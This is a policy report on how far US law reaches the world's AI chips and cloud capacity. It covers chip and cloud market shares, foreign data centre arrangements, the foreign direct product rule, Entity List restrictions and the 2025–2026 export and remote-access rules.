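The United States can reach an estimated 95 per cent or more of AI computing power on at least one ground, because 95 per cent is the largest share it can reach on any single ground. The remaining 5 per cent or so consists mostly of Huawei chips in China.

That 95 per cent overstates what the US government could do at short notice. Export controls on American designs mainly affect future shipments, so a Saudi company that already has its Nvidia chips can keep running them. An order to an American cloud company, however, can cut a customer off from chips already in service. Chips on American territory are the most exposed, because US courts and police can enforce an order there without help from another government. The shares by location and ownership are therefore the better guide to the effect of a sudden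 cut-off, while the share by design matters more over several years, as new chips replace and outnumber the old ones.

### Owning computing power and using it

Most companies that develop frontier models own little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and in 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Hardware can also be leased through several companies in turn. According to Epoch AI's database, the plan for one cluster at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was for Oracle to lease it, Microsoft to lease it from Oracle, and OpenAI to rent it from Microsoft.

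Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and running their models in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
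| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the world's operating chips if installation takes three months and 51 per cent if it takes six. Epoch AI concludes that the five together probably used less than half of the total, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent.

The estimate for OpenAI has the best support. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which the researchers converted into a number of chips using the power draw of Nvidia's servers. As a check, they made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of spending on cloud services and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first result. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity for investors.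 For DeepMind and Meta, the researchers had to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between AI labs and other work.

Much of the remaining computing power has other uses. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts and videos, and about half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business. Smaller developers, open-weight models and scientific models probably use much of the rest. A government order forcing a hyperscaler to drop a foreign customer could therefore disrupt far more than the customer's access to frontier models.

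Frontier developers use a growing share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year, while the world's total has roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic both kept up that pace, their combined share would double in about two and a half years. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal didn't change the chips' owner or location, so the figures for US jurisdiction stayed the same.

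The government can restrict a developer that rents chips by giving an order to the developer itself or to the company that owns the chips. This also applies to a Chinese company that rents from an American cloud company, even though it owns no chips that the government could restrict.

### Why single sites matter more than national totals

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Chips scattered across many small data centres are much less useful for this, even if they add up to the same number of H100-equivalents.

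Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by combining four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their chips more than any American lab does, which is difficult when those companies are competing with one another. Huawei has partly followed the approach Huang describes with a system that closely links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72. But this approach requires more chips, and Huawei makes only about a quarter as many as Nvidia.

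The world's largest AI data centres are American. The biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 at the end of 2025. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000, which is 7 per cent of Colossus 2's total.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the Horinger site's growth in satellite images, where moving fans on the cooling towers indicate that a building is in use. The site had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion so far. The researchers expect it to reach 141,000 in early 2028. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site in early 2028 would have about 5 million H100-equivalents, and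 Horinger would have less than 3 per cent as many.

Chinese developers can get around the shortage of large domestic sites by renting abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide only about a fifth of China's total computing power but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese labs had trained six leading models using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese labs can obtain only by renting or smuggling. Because some of the most useful capacity is outside China and uses American designs, the United States can affect Chinese training more than China's small share of the world's chips suggests.

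The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI training as China, yet American models lead by only a few months. The institute attributes the small gap partly to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this aggressively and maliciously. Limits on chips cannot prevent distillation, since a developer needs only enough access to the stronger model to collect its answers.

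## American-run cloud capacity outside the United States

American companies earn about three-quarters of the world's cloud revenue, and three of them earn about 70 per cent of Europe's. Foreign customers often use data centres in their own countries, so the data and the chips can both be outside the United States. US law still reaches these customers through the American companies that run the data centres.

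Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, base US authority over American cloud companies abroad on the nationality principle of international law, under which a state may make rules for its own citizens and companies when they act in other countries. An American cloud company in Frankfurt therefore has to obey both the US and German governments, and when their orders conflict, the outcome depends on which government can enforce its own.

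### Who sells the world's cloud services

Most published cloud market shares come from Synergy Research Group, which estimates what customers spend on rented servers, storage and software development tools, and on private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. This spending totalled $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon had 26 per cent, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent.

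Smaller American companies add to that 61 per cent. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists Oracle at 4 per cent, SpaceX at 3 per cent, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce at 2 per cent each, which brings the American total to 74 per cent. Five more American companies have about 1 per cent each. Alibaba has 4 per cent, and six other Chinese companies have about 1 per cent each.

China is the one large market that American companies do not lead. It allows foreign-owned companies to provide data centre services only through local partners, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on its proposed cloud and AI law. In mid-2024 the six largest providers in China were all Chinese, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google were the top three in every other region.

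The widely quoted figure of 70 per cent for the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the European cloud market also comes from Synergy Research Group. Its *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) gives the figure and values the market at €61 billion in 2024. The Next Web's *Europe’s cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one* gives the same figure for early 2026 without naming a source. In February 2026, CNBC reported newer Synergy data that put the three companies above 70 per cent and European providers below 15 per cent.

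European providers' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, so their share fell from 29 to 15 per cent. The largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each have 2 per cent of the market.

### What revenue shows about AI capacity

These shares are a poor measure of who runs the world's AI chips. Only about a third of cloud revenue comes from AI services, according to TelecomTV, and the rest comes from services such as ordinary servers, databases and storage. Specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave had 5 per cent of the whole market in early 2026 but "a substantially larger share of AI-focused segments", according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026).

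Revenue also leaves out the chips that a company keeps for its own use. Meta, one of the five American hyperscalers, is not among the cloud providers with at least 1 per cent of the market. Other chips may be counted twice. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google and sells access to the models it runs there, so the same chip can bring in revenue for two companies in the ranking.

Revenue from European customers is more useful for estimating how much business an order to a few companies would disrupt than for showing where the machines are, since providers can deliver cloud services across borders. Measured by revenue, US government orders to three companies could affect most of Europe's cloud spending.

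### Counting the data centres themselves

In 2024, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of the Oxford Internet Institute surveyed where large public clouds offer AI chips. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises their classification of countries. "Compute North" countries have enough infrastructure to develop AI models, "Compute South" countries can mainly run finished ones, and "Compute Desert" countries have no meaningful AI capacity. A few countries host most of the advanced chips.

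This classification shows what a country has on its territory, but a country in the Compute North may depend entirely on foreign companies to run its chips. To study this dependence, Richardson and colleagues listed 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. They recorded each operator's nationality and used investment size to approximate computing power, because few projects have public information about their chips.

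| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for nearly half of the investment, because their sites were much larger. By investment, American companies were the only known operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only known operators in 8. Projects worth more than $10 billion in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

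To estimate how much of the world's computing power the United States can reach, the researchers combined these results with a Synergy estimate that 54 per cent of capacity is on American soil. If American companies run 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, the total is 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or 76 per cent. Replacing 48 per cent with the 56 per cent share for AI projects gives a total of 80 per cent.

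The 54 per cent comes from a count of hyperscale data centres of every kind, so a calculation based on AI chips is better. At the end of 2025, about 69 per cent of AI computing power was in the United States and about 9 per cent was in China, where American companies run very little. That leaves 22 per cent elsewhere. If American companies run 56 per cent of that, the United States can reach 81 per cent of the world's AI computing power because of where it is or who runs it. If the projects with unknown operators follow the same pattern as the rest, the American share of foreign AI investment rises to 75 per cent and the total to 85 per cent.

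Both results are rough because the list of projects ends in the third quarter of 2024 and includes planned sites, some of which will never open. The same investment also buys different amounts of computing power in different countries. Even so, this range of 81 to 85 per cent is a better guide to the effect of a sudden cut-off than the 95 per cent figure for American-designed chips.

### Three ways to run a foreign data centre

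The hospital in Frankfurt could get its computing power in three ways, each of which exposes it to different US powers.

| Arrangement | Cut-off power | Data-access power |
|---|---|---|
| An American company owns and runs the data centre | The US government can order the company to stop the service, and can block new chips | It can order the company to hand over data or assist surveillance |
| An American company leases space from a local owner and runs its own servers there | The same | The same |
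| A local company runs the data centre with American chips and software | It can block new chips, updates and support, but normally cannot order the operator to stop | It normally cannot give the operator orders, though its agencies can still collect data abroad without a provider's help |

Local ownership of the building makes almost no difference. In a leased, or "co-location", data centre, the owner provides space, power, cooling and security, while the tenant installs and manages the servers. If the US government ordered the tenant to stop serving the hospital, the German owner could keep the electricity on but could not restore the hospital's access. Chavez notes that the American providers hold most of the important controls, including accounts, updates and encryption.

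The European Commission reports that owners of European data centres often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google before it opens, and that these three companies are expected to account for 65 per cent of European demand for data centres by 2028. Counting German-owned buildings would therefore greatly overstate how much capacity is beyond the reach of an American order.

A local operator gives the hospital more protection, but not complete protection. A court can apply the CLOUD Act to a foreign company that does enough business in the United States to fall under American jurisdiction. The operator also needs American-designed chips, which Richardson and colleagues found in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

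Customers can't always tell which arrangement they have. Many European telecoms companies that entered the cloud business became resellers of American services, so a customer who signs with a local company may be using an American-run service. An American company can also buy a local provider. The Commission cites the planned takeover of Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider, by the American company Kyndryl. Solvinity supports the system that 16.5 million people in the Netherlands use to prove their identity to the tax office and other public bodies. If the takeover went ahead, US legal orders to Kyndryl could reach that system even if its servers stayed where they are.

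Leaving an American provider takes time and money. Providers charge customers to move their data out, and applications built with one provider's tools often need rewriting to run on another's. The French companies OVHcloud and Scaleway each offer around 80 services, compared with more than 200 from Amazon, so a customer may need several European suppliers to replace one American one. Data centre capacity is also short. The European Commission estimates that the EU has 12.4 gigawatts installed, almost 3 gigawatts less than it needs. A hospital might be able to switch providers over several years, but not in the days after a cut-off.

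### The Gulf: local money, American operators

The US government has negotiated the terms on which the United Arab Emirates may host large amounts of American AI hardware. Under the first agreement, made in April 2024, Microsoft would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and G42 would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. According to Chavez, this deal set governance terms between the companies, and the later US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership set them between the two governments.

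In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, equal to about 40 per cent of the EU's installed data centre capacity that year. G42, OpenAI and Oracle announced that G42 would build the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. An Emirati company would own the site and American companies would run it, as in a leased data centre in Frankfurt. The US government could give orders to OpenAI and Oracle about the service and its data, but would have to rely mainly on export licences for any chips that G42 runs itself. New rules for data centres now apply to those licences.

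The partnership includes security standards, audits and joint oversight. Chavez writes that these terms mostly protect American technology from diversion, in which a buyer passes chips or computing power to someone the United States has barred from having them. They add to American control because the US government can check how the chips are used after delivery and withhold the next shipment if it objects.

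In return, the Trump administration promised the Emirates continued access to American chips for as long as they keep to the security terms. Officials called this promise "ironclad" after the partnership's first working group met in spring 2026.

The promise covers only the supply of chips, and Chavez points out that it is neither a law nor a general pledge against cut-offs. It does not stop the US government from demanding data from American operators or ordering them to drop a customer. It also depends on the Emirates' compliance, so the two governments could disagree over whether the Emirates had broken the terms. A future president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

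Chavez argues that breaking such a public promise without a good reason would still harm the United States. That is plausible, since other buyers would trust later assurances less. The Emirates also have some bargaining power, because American companies that operate there would lose business in a cut-off. But this protection is political, and it would be weakest in a serious dispute, which is when the Emirates would most need it.

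### The American AI Exports Program

The US government wants to sell similar infrastructure to many more countries. An executive order of July 2025 created what is now the American AI Exports Program, which supports "full-stack" packages of AI hardware, data storage, cloud services and networking that a group of companies sells together. According to the European Commission, only American providers can supply these packages. Buyers of priority packages get diplomatic and financial support from the US government, and a working system they don't have to assemble from many suppliers.

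The programme presents American technology as a way for a country to gain "sovereignty" by having its own AI infrastructure. Legally, a full package does nearly the opposite, because the company providing its cloud services must obey US orders. A buyer may still prefer the package to weaker infrastructure or a similar dependence on China.

Chavez proposes using the programme to reduce that exposure. In each deal, the US government would agree to limits on cut-offs and data demands, and the companies would have to provide customer-held encryption keys, access logs and a practical way to leave. Companies already sell most of these features, but they cannot promise that the service will stay on, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. Only the government can make that promise, and a later administration could withdraw it unless Congress had written it into law.

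## How the foreign direct product rule reaches chips made abroad

TSMC makes most American-designed AI chips in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule puts them under US export law because TSMC uses American machines and software. The rule can also cover a chip that no American company designed, bought or sold.

BIS's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), lists twelve versions of the rule. Six directly concern AI chips or the machines that make them, and most of the others deal with military goods, spacecraft, Russia and Iran.

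### The two parts of the test

Every version of the rule covers an item only if it falls within two scopes. The product scope concerns how the item was made, and the other concerns where it is going, what it is for or who will receive it.

A foreign-made item can meet the product scope in two ways. It may be the "direct product" of listed American technology or software, meaning the immediate result of using them. It may also come from a factory that is itself a direct product of such technology or software, or that has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one such machine is enough. Under BIS's current text, the machine counts even if it was built outside the United States, as long as it is a direct product of the listed American technology or software.

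In most versions of the rule, the second scope applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the destination, use or user. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness that a fact is highly probable, so sellers cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

### How powerful a chip has to be

The version written for AI chips is section 734.9(h) of the EAR, the advanced computing rule. It covers only chips and computers in certain categories of the Commerce Control List, and the main measure for placing a processor in them is total processing performance (TPP):

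TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula has a factor of two. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip supports several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

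Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It can do twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises double these speeds for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS does not count those.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit MacTOPS | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 74 | about 2,400 |
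| A100 | 156 | about 5,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 495 | about 15,800 |
| B200 | 1,125 | about 36,000 |

The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800. It also includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have enough computing power per square millimetre of silicon. Without that second limit, a designer could divide one large controlled chip into several small uncontrolled ones.

TPP does not measure memory, which matters a lot for running trained models. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP low enough to avoid the licence requirement, but gave it faster memory than the H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

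### A German chip made in Taiwan

Suppose a company in Munich designs an AI chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, has TSMC make it, and wants to sell it to a hospital in Frankfurt. The company has no American owners or staff, and the chip has no American parts.

The chip meets the product scope because its total processing performance (TPP) is above 4,800 and TSMC's factory depends on American equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all based in California, supply machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. The Munich engineers probably used American design software too. Lawyers could argue over whether the immediate product of that software is the chip or only the design, but the chip meets the scope either way because of the factory's equipment.

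The chip also meets the second scope, because section 734.9(h) covers chips "destined to any location worldwide", so it is subject to the EAR even when shipped from Taiwan to Frankfurt. The Munich company does not normally need a licence for that sale. The company would need one to sell the same chip to a company in Shanghai, or to that company's subsidiary in Frankfurt, even though no American would be involved in either sale.

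TSMC has to make its own checks, because BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip shipped by a factory is a data-centre chip in the strictest category unless the factory shows otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left factories fewer ways to rebut this presumption when BIS has not approved the chip's designer.

### When the buyer is on the Entity List

The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign companies and organisations that face special licence requirements. Some entries have a footnote that applies a broader version of the foreign direct product rule to them. Footnote 1 covers Huawei and related companies, and footnote 4 covers Chinese organisations that BIS links to advanced computing.

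For these buyers, any product of a factory with essential American equipment can be subject to the EAR regardless of its TPP, even a simple chip for a router. The rule can also apply when the listed company is not the customer. If a Thai manufacturer buys the Munich company's chip to put in a circuit board that Huawei has ordered, the sale is covered as long as the seller knows about the order.

The rule can also stop a listed company from having its own chip designs manufactured. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List under footnote 4. Factories then needed a licence to send those companies the chips they had ordered, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

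| What the Munich company sells | Buyer | Does it need a US licence? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip, TPP 8,000 | Hospital in Frankfurt | Normally no |
| AI chip, TPP 8,000 | Company in Shanghai | Yes |
| AI chip, TPP 8,000 | Frankfurt subsidiary of a Shanghai company | Yes |
| Simple router chip | Unlisted company in Shanghai | Normally no |
| Simple router chip | Huawei, in any country | Yes |

### Why counting American parts gives a different answer

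The other main way foreign-made goods come under the EAR is the *de minimis* rule, which sets a threshold of 25 or 10 per cent for controlled American content.

If a German machine worth €1 million contains €200,000 of controlled American parts, its American share is 20 per cent, which is below the threshold for most countries but above the one for Iran. The Munich company's chip has no American parts, so it would be exempt for every country under this test. It is subject to the EAR only because of how TSMC made it, which brings it under the foreign direct product rule.

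A manufacturer can often get below a *de minimis* threshold by replacing American parts. Avoiding the foreign direct product rule is much harder, because the manufacturer would have to find a factory that uses no essential American equipment.

For some chipmaking machines, BIS has set the *de minimis* threshold at zero. A single controlled American chip can bring a Japanese machine under the EAR if the machine is going to China. However, BIS does not apply the zero threshold to one type of lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, if the exporting country has put that machine on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. The United States has less need to claim jurisdiction over a machine when the exporting country already controls its export.

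### How the rule grew

The first version of the foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. Its modern successor covers only foreign-made goods that are already under national security controls and are bound for certain countries.

The first major expansion of the rule targeted Huawei. BIS put the company on the Entity List in 2019, but TSMC could keep making its chips because they contained little American material. BIS extended the rule to chips Huawei designed in May 2020, and to almost any chip for Huawei in August. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign Produced Items* noted in 2022 that BIS could apply the August rule to other companies just by changing their entries on the list.

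BIS did this later in 2022 with footnote 4. By then it had also used the rule against whole countries. BIS announced versions for Russia and Belarus less than 24 hours after Russian forces invaded Ukraine, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

In October 2022, BIS introduced the advanced computing rule and a separate rule for Chinese supercomputers. The supercomputer rule covers any foreign-made item that meets its product scope, so it could apply to a network switch or a spare part.

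The first advanced computing controls applied only to chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but were still powerful. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed condition and brought both chips under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China to about 40 countries, to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through them.

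In December 2024, BIS targeted the supplies China needs to make its own AI chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korea, and created two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking machines. One applies to shipments to China and other arms-embargoed countries, and the other to companies that BIS marks with a new footnote 5. Under the footnote 5 rule, a machine can be subject to the EAR because it contains a chip from a factory with American equipment, even if the machine's maker used no American equipment.

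The same regulation put software keys under the controls that apply to the programs they unlock. A Chinese chip designer might therefore be unable to renew its licence for an American program it has already installed.

### Worldwide coverage, selective licences

Until January 2025, the Munich company's chip would not have been subject to the EAR when shipped to a German hospital. The advanced computing rule covered only chips going to certain countries, or to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended it to chips going anywhere in the world, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

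The AI Diffusion Rule also had a foreign direct product rule for models, which treated a data centre with American chips as a factory and certain powerful models trained there as its products. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026, including the category for model weights. But BIS kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h).

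BIS requires licences for far fewer places than the foreign direct product rule covers. Before the November 2026 change, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The November change added five countries.

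Chips are already subject to the EAR whatever their destination, so BIS can require licences for another country without extending its jurisdiction. To influence which German data centres could buy the Munich company's chip, the US government would only have to change the licensing rules.

BIS applied the headquarters test to foreign subsidiaries in November 2023, but its later decisions left the rules unclear. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the uncertainty to the AI Diffusion Rule, which moved the license requirement for the most powerful chips into a worldwide licensing system. When BIS said it would not enforce that system, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied.

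In May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the licence requirement still applied. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid it by buying the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

### Letting the H200 into China

The executive branch can loosen these controls as quickly as it tightens them. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the newer B200 does not.

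An exporter still needs a licence and must meet several conditions. According to BIS (2026), the exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply and that making chips for China will not divert factory capacity anywhere in the world from similar or better chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance.

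Because of the testing requirement, a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China. The government can then charge the 25 per cent import duty that President Trump imposed on such chips the same month. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the import duty raises money from the same sale. Customs officers can also seize the chips while they are in the United States.

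### The warning about Huawei's chips

In May 2025, BIS warned that companies anywhere in the world risked breaking US export law by using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS had first said that using them was a violation, but soon changed the wording to say that it risked being one.

The warning combined the foreign direct product rule with another part of the EAR, which forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item if they know that supplying it broke the EAR. Huawei has been subject to the footnote 1 rule since 2020, so the TSMC-made dies in its leading 2025 chip needed a licence even if they went through another company. Chinese factories that make Ascend chips with American machines also need one. If nobody obtained the licence, a Malaysian data centre that knowingly runs the chips could be breaking US law even if it never deals with an American.

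That month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans for a national AI system using Huawei's chips, then withdrew the remarks within a day or so. The ministry didn't explain why, so the warning may not have been the cause. BIS has much less influence over users in China, many of whom cannot legally buy the best American chips and so have little to lose by defying it.

### Companies that listed companies own

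A company on the Entity List can try to avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that is not on it. On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least half.

Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* shows how the calculation works along a chain of companies. If one listed company owns 35 per cent of company C and another owns 15 per cent, company C is restricted. If company C owns half of company D, company D is restricted as well, even though the two listed companies' combined stake in it is only 25 per cent. A subsidiary's listing does not restrict its parent.

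A small shareholder can trigger the foreign direct product rule. When several listed parties own an affiliate, it faces the strictest restrictions that apply to any of them, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). If Huawei owned 5 per cent of a customer and other listed parties owned 45 per cent, the Munich company would need a licence to sell that customer even a simple router chip.

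The Affiliates Rule is not in force. The United States suspended it from 10 November 2025 in return for China's suspension of export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). During the suspension, a seller can still break the law by supplying a subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent.

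### The objection from international law

The foreign direct product rule bases US authority over the sale on the origin of the technology. The usual grounds in international law are nationality and territory, but neither applies here because the Munich company and TSMC are not American and the sale takes place outside the United States. Other governments have disputed for decades that the technology's origin is a sufficient connection.

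The best-known dispute began in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality that gives a state authority over whoever holds them. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its equipment despite the US ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

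The US government's main defence is national security. Under international law's protective principle, a state may regulate some foreign conduct that threatens its security. BIS argues in the December 2024 regulation that China could use advanced chips for weapons design and mass surveillance, and that one purpose of ECRA is to restrict products of American technology that could harm US security. These arguments concern BIS's authority under American law, but a US statute cannot determine how far international law lets the United States regulate foreigners.

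Another defence of the rule is that companies consent to it, since those that buy American machines or software usually accept export conditions in the contract and could buy elsewhere. This argument works fairly well for TSMC, and for the Munich company if it licensed American design software. It is weaker for a Thai manufacturer that buys the finished chip and has no contract with an American supplier, especially since there may be no comparable chip made without American equipment.

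China challenged the October 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization, and the United States replied that the organisation had no right to review national security decisions. For a foreign company, the problem is more likely to be a conflict between US law and another country's law. Under the EAR, complying with the regulations does not excuse a company from its obligations under foreign law.

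### Why foreign companies comply

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, then one of its largest customers, because it had more to lose by continuing. Most of its biggest customers are American, and its factories need American machines, spare parts and technical support. BIS could cut off much of that supply by putting TSMC on the Entity List or by issuing a denial order, which would bar TSMC from dealing in items subject to the EAR.

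BIS also fines companies that misjudge the rule. In April 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7 million drives, which BIS said were made with equipment covered by the rule. Seagate's two main rivals had stopped supplying Huawei when the 2020 rule took effect.

Suppliers extend the rule's reach through their contracts and paperwork. BIS publishes a model certificate in which a supplier states that its product would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain destinations or users. The certificate is voluntary, but it helps a buyer show that it made proper checks. A company with thousands of parts may prefer to demand one from every supplier rather than investigate each factory.

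The US government can put similar pressure on other countries. When BIS issued the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

These threats work best against companies that still depend on American suppliers or customers. Huawei has already lost most of that access, and smugglers try to keep their names off the paperwork. BIS therefore relies mainly on TSMC, the memory makers and the toolmakers to refuse the sale.

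## Licences for what foreign data centres do with their chips

For years, US export law restricted who could receive advanced AI chips but not who could use them over a network. A company in Shanghai could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but it could rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule that requires licences when foreign data centres provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

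This kind of renting, known as remote access, grew as the chip controls tightened. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. In Pak's *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says companies in the region could buy the chips legally and rent them to Chinese customers.

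### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control the spread of computing power by limiting how many chips most countries could import. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips and divided countries into three tiers, which Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes.

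| Tier | Treatment of chip exports |
|---|---|
| 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No limit and no licence, except for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country |
| China and other arms-embargoed countries, and Macau | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal, including for their companies abroad |
| All other countries | Licence or exception required, with a default allocation of 790 million TPP (BIS's measure of computing power) per country |

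An allocation of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H100s. A government could get up to twice as much by making security commitments to the United States.

The rule would also have limited how much American cloud companies built abroad. Companies from the United States and some allied countries could have applied for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). They could have put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.

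BIS also placed the weights of some AI models under export controls for the first time. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) that the control covered closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Sending the weights to another country required a licence unless an exception applied, and BIS would by default refuse licences for destinations outside the 18 allies. By Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, the control would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5.

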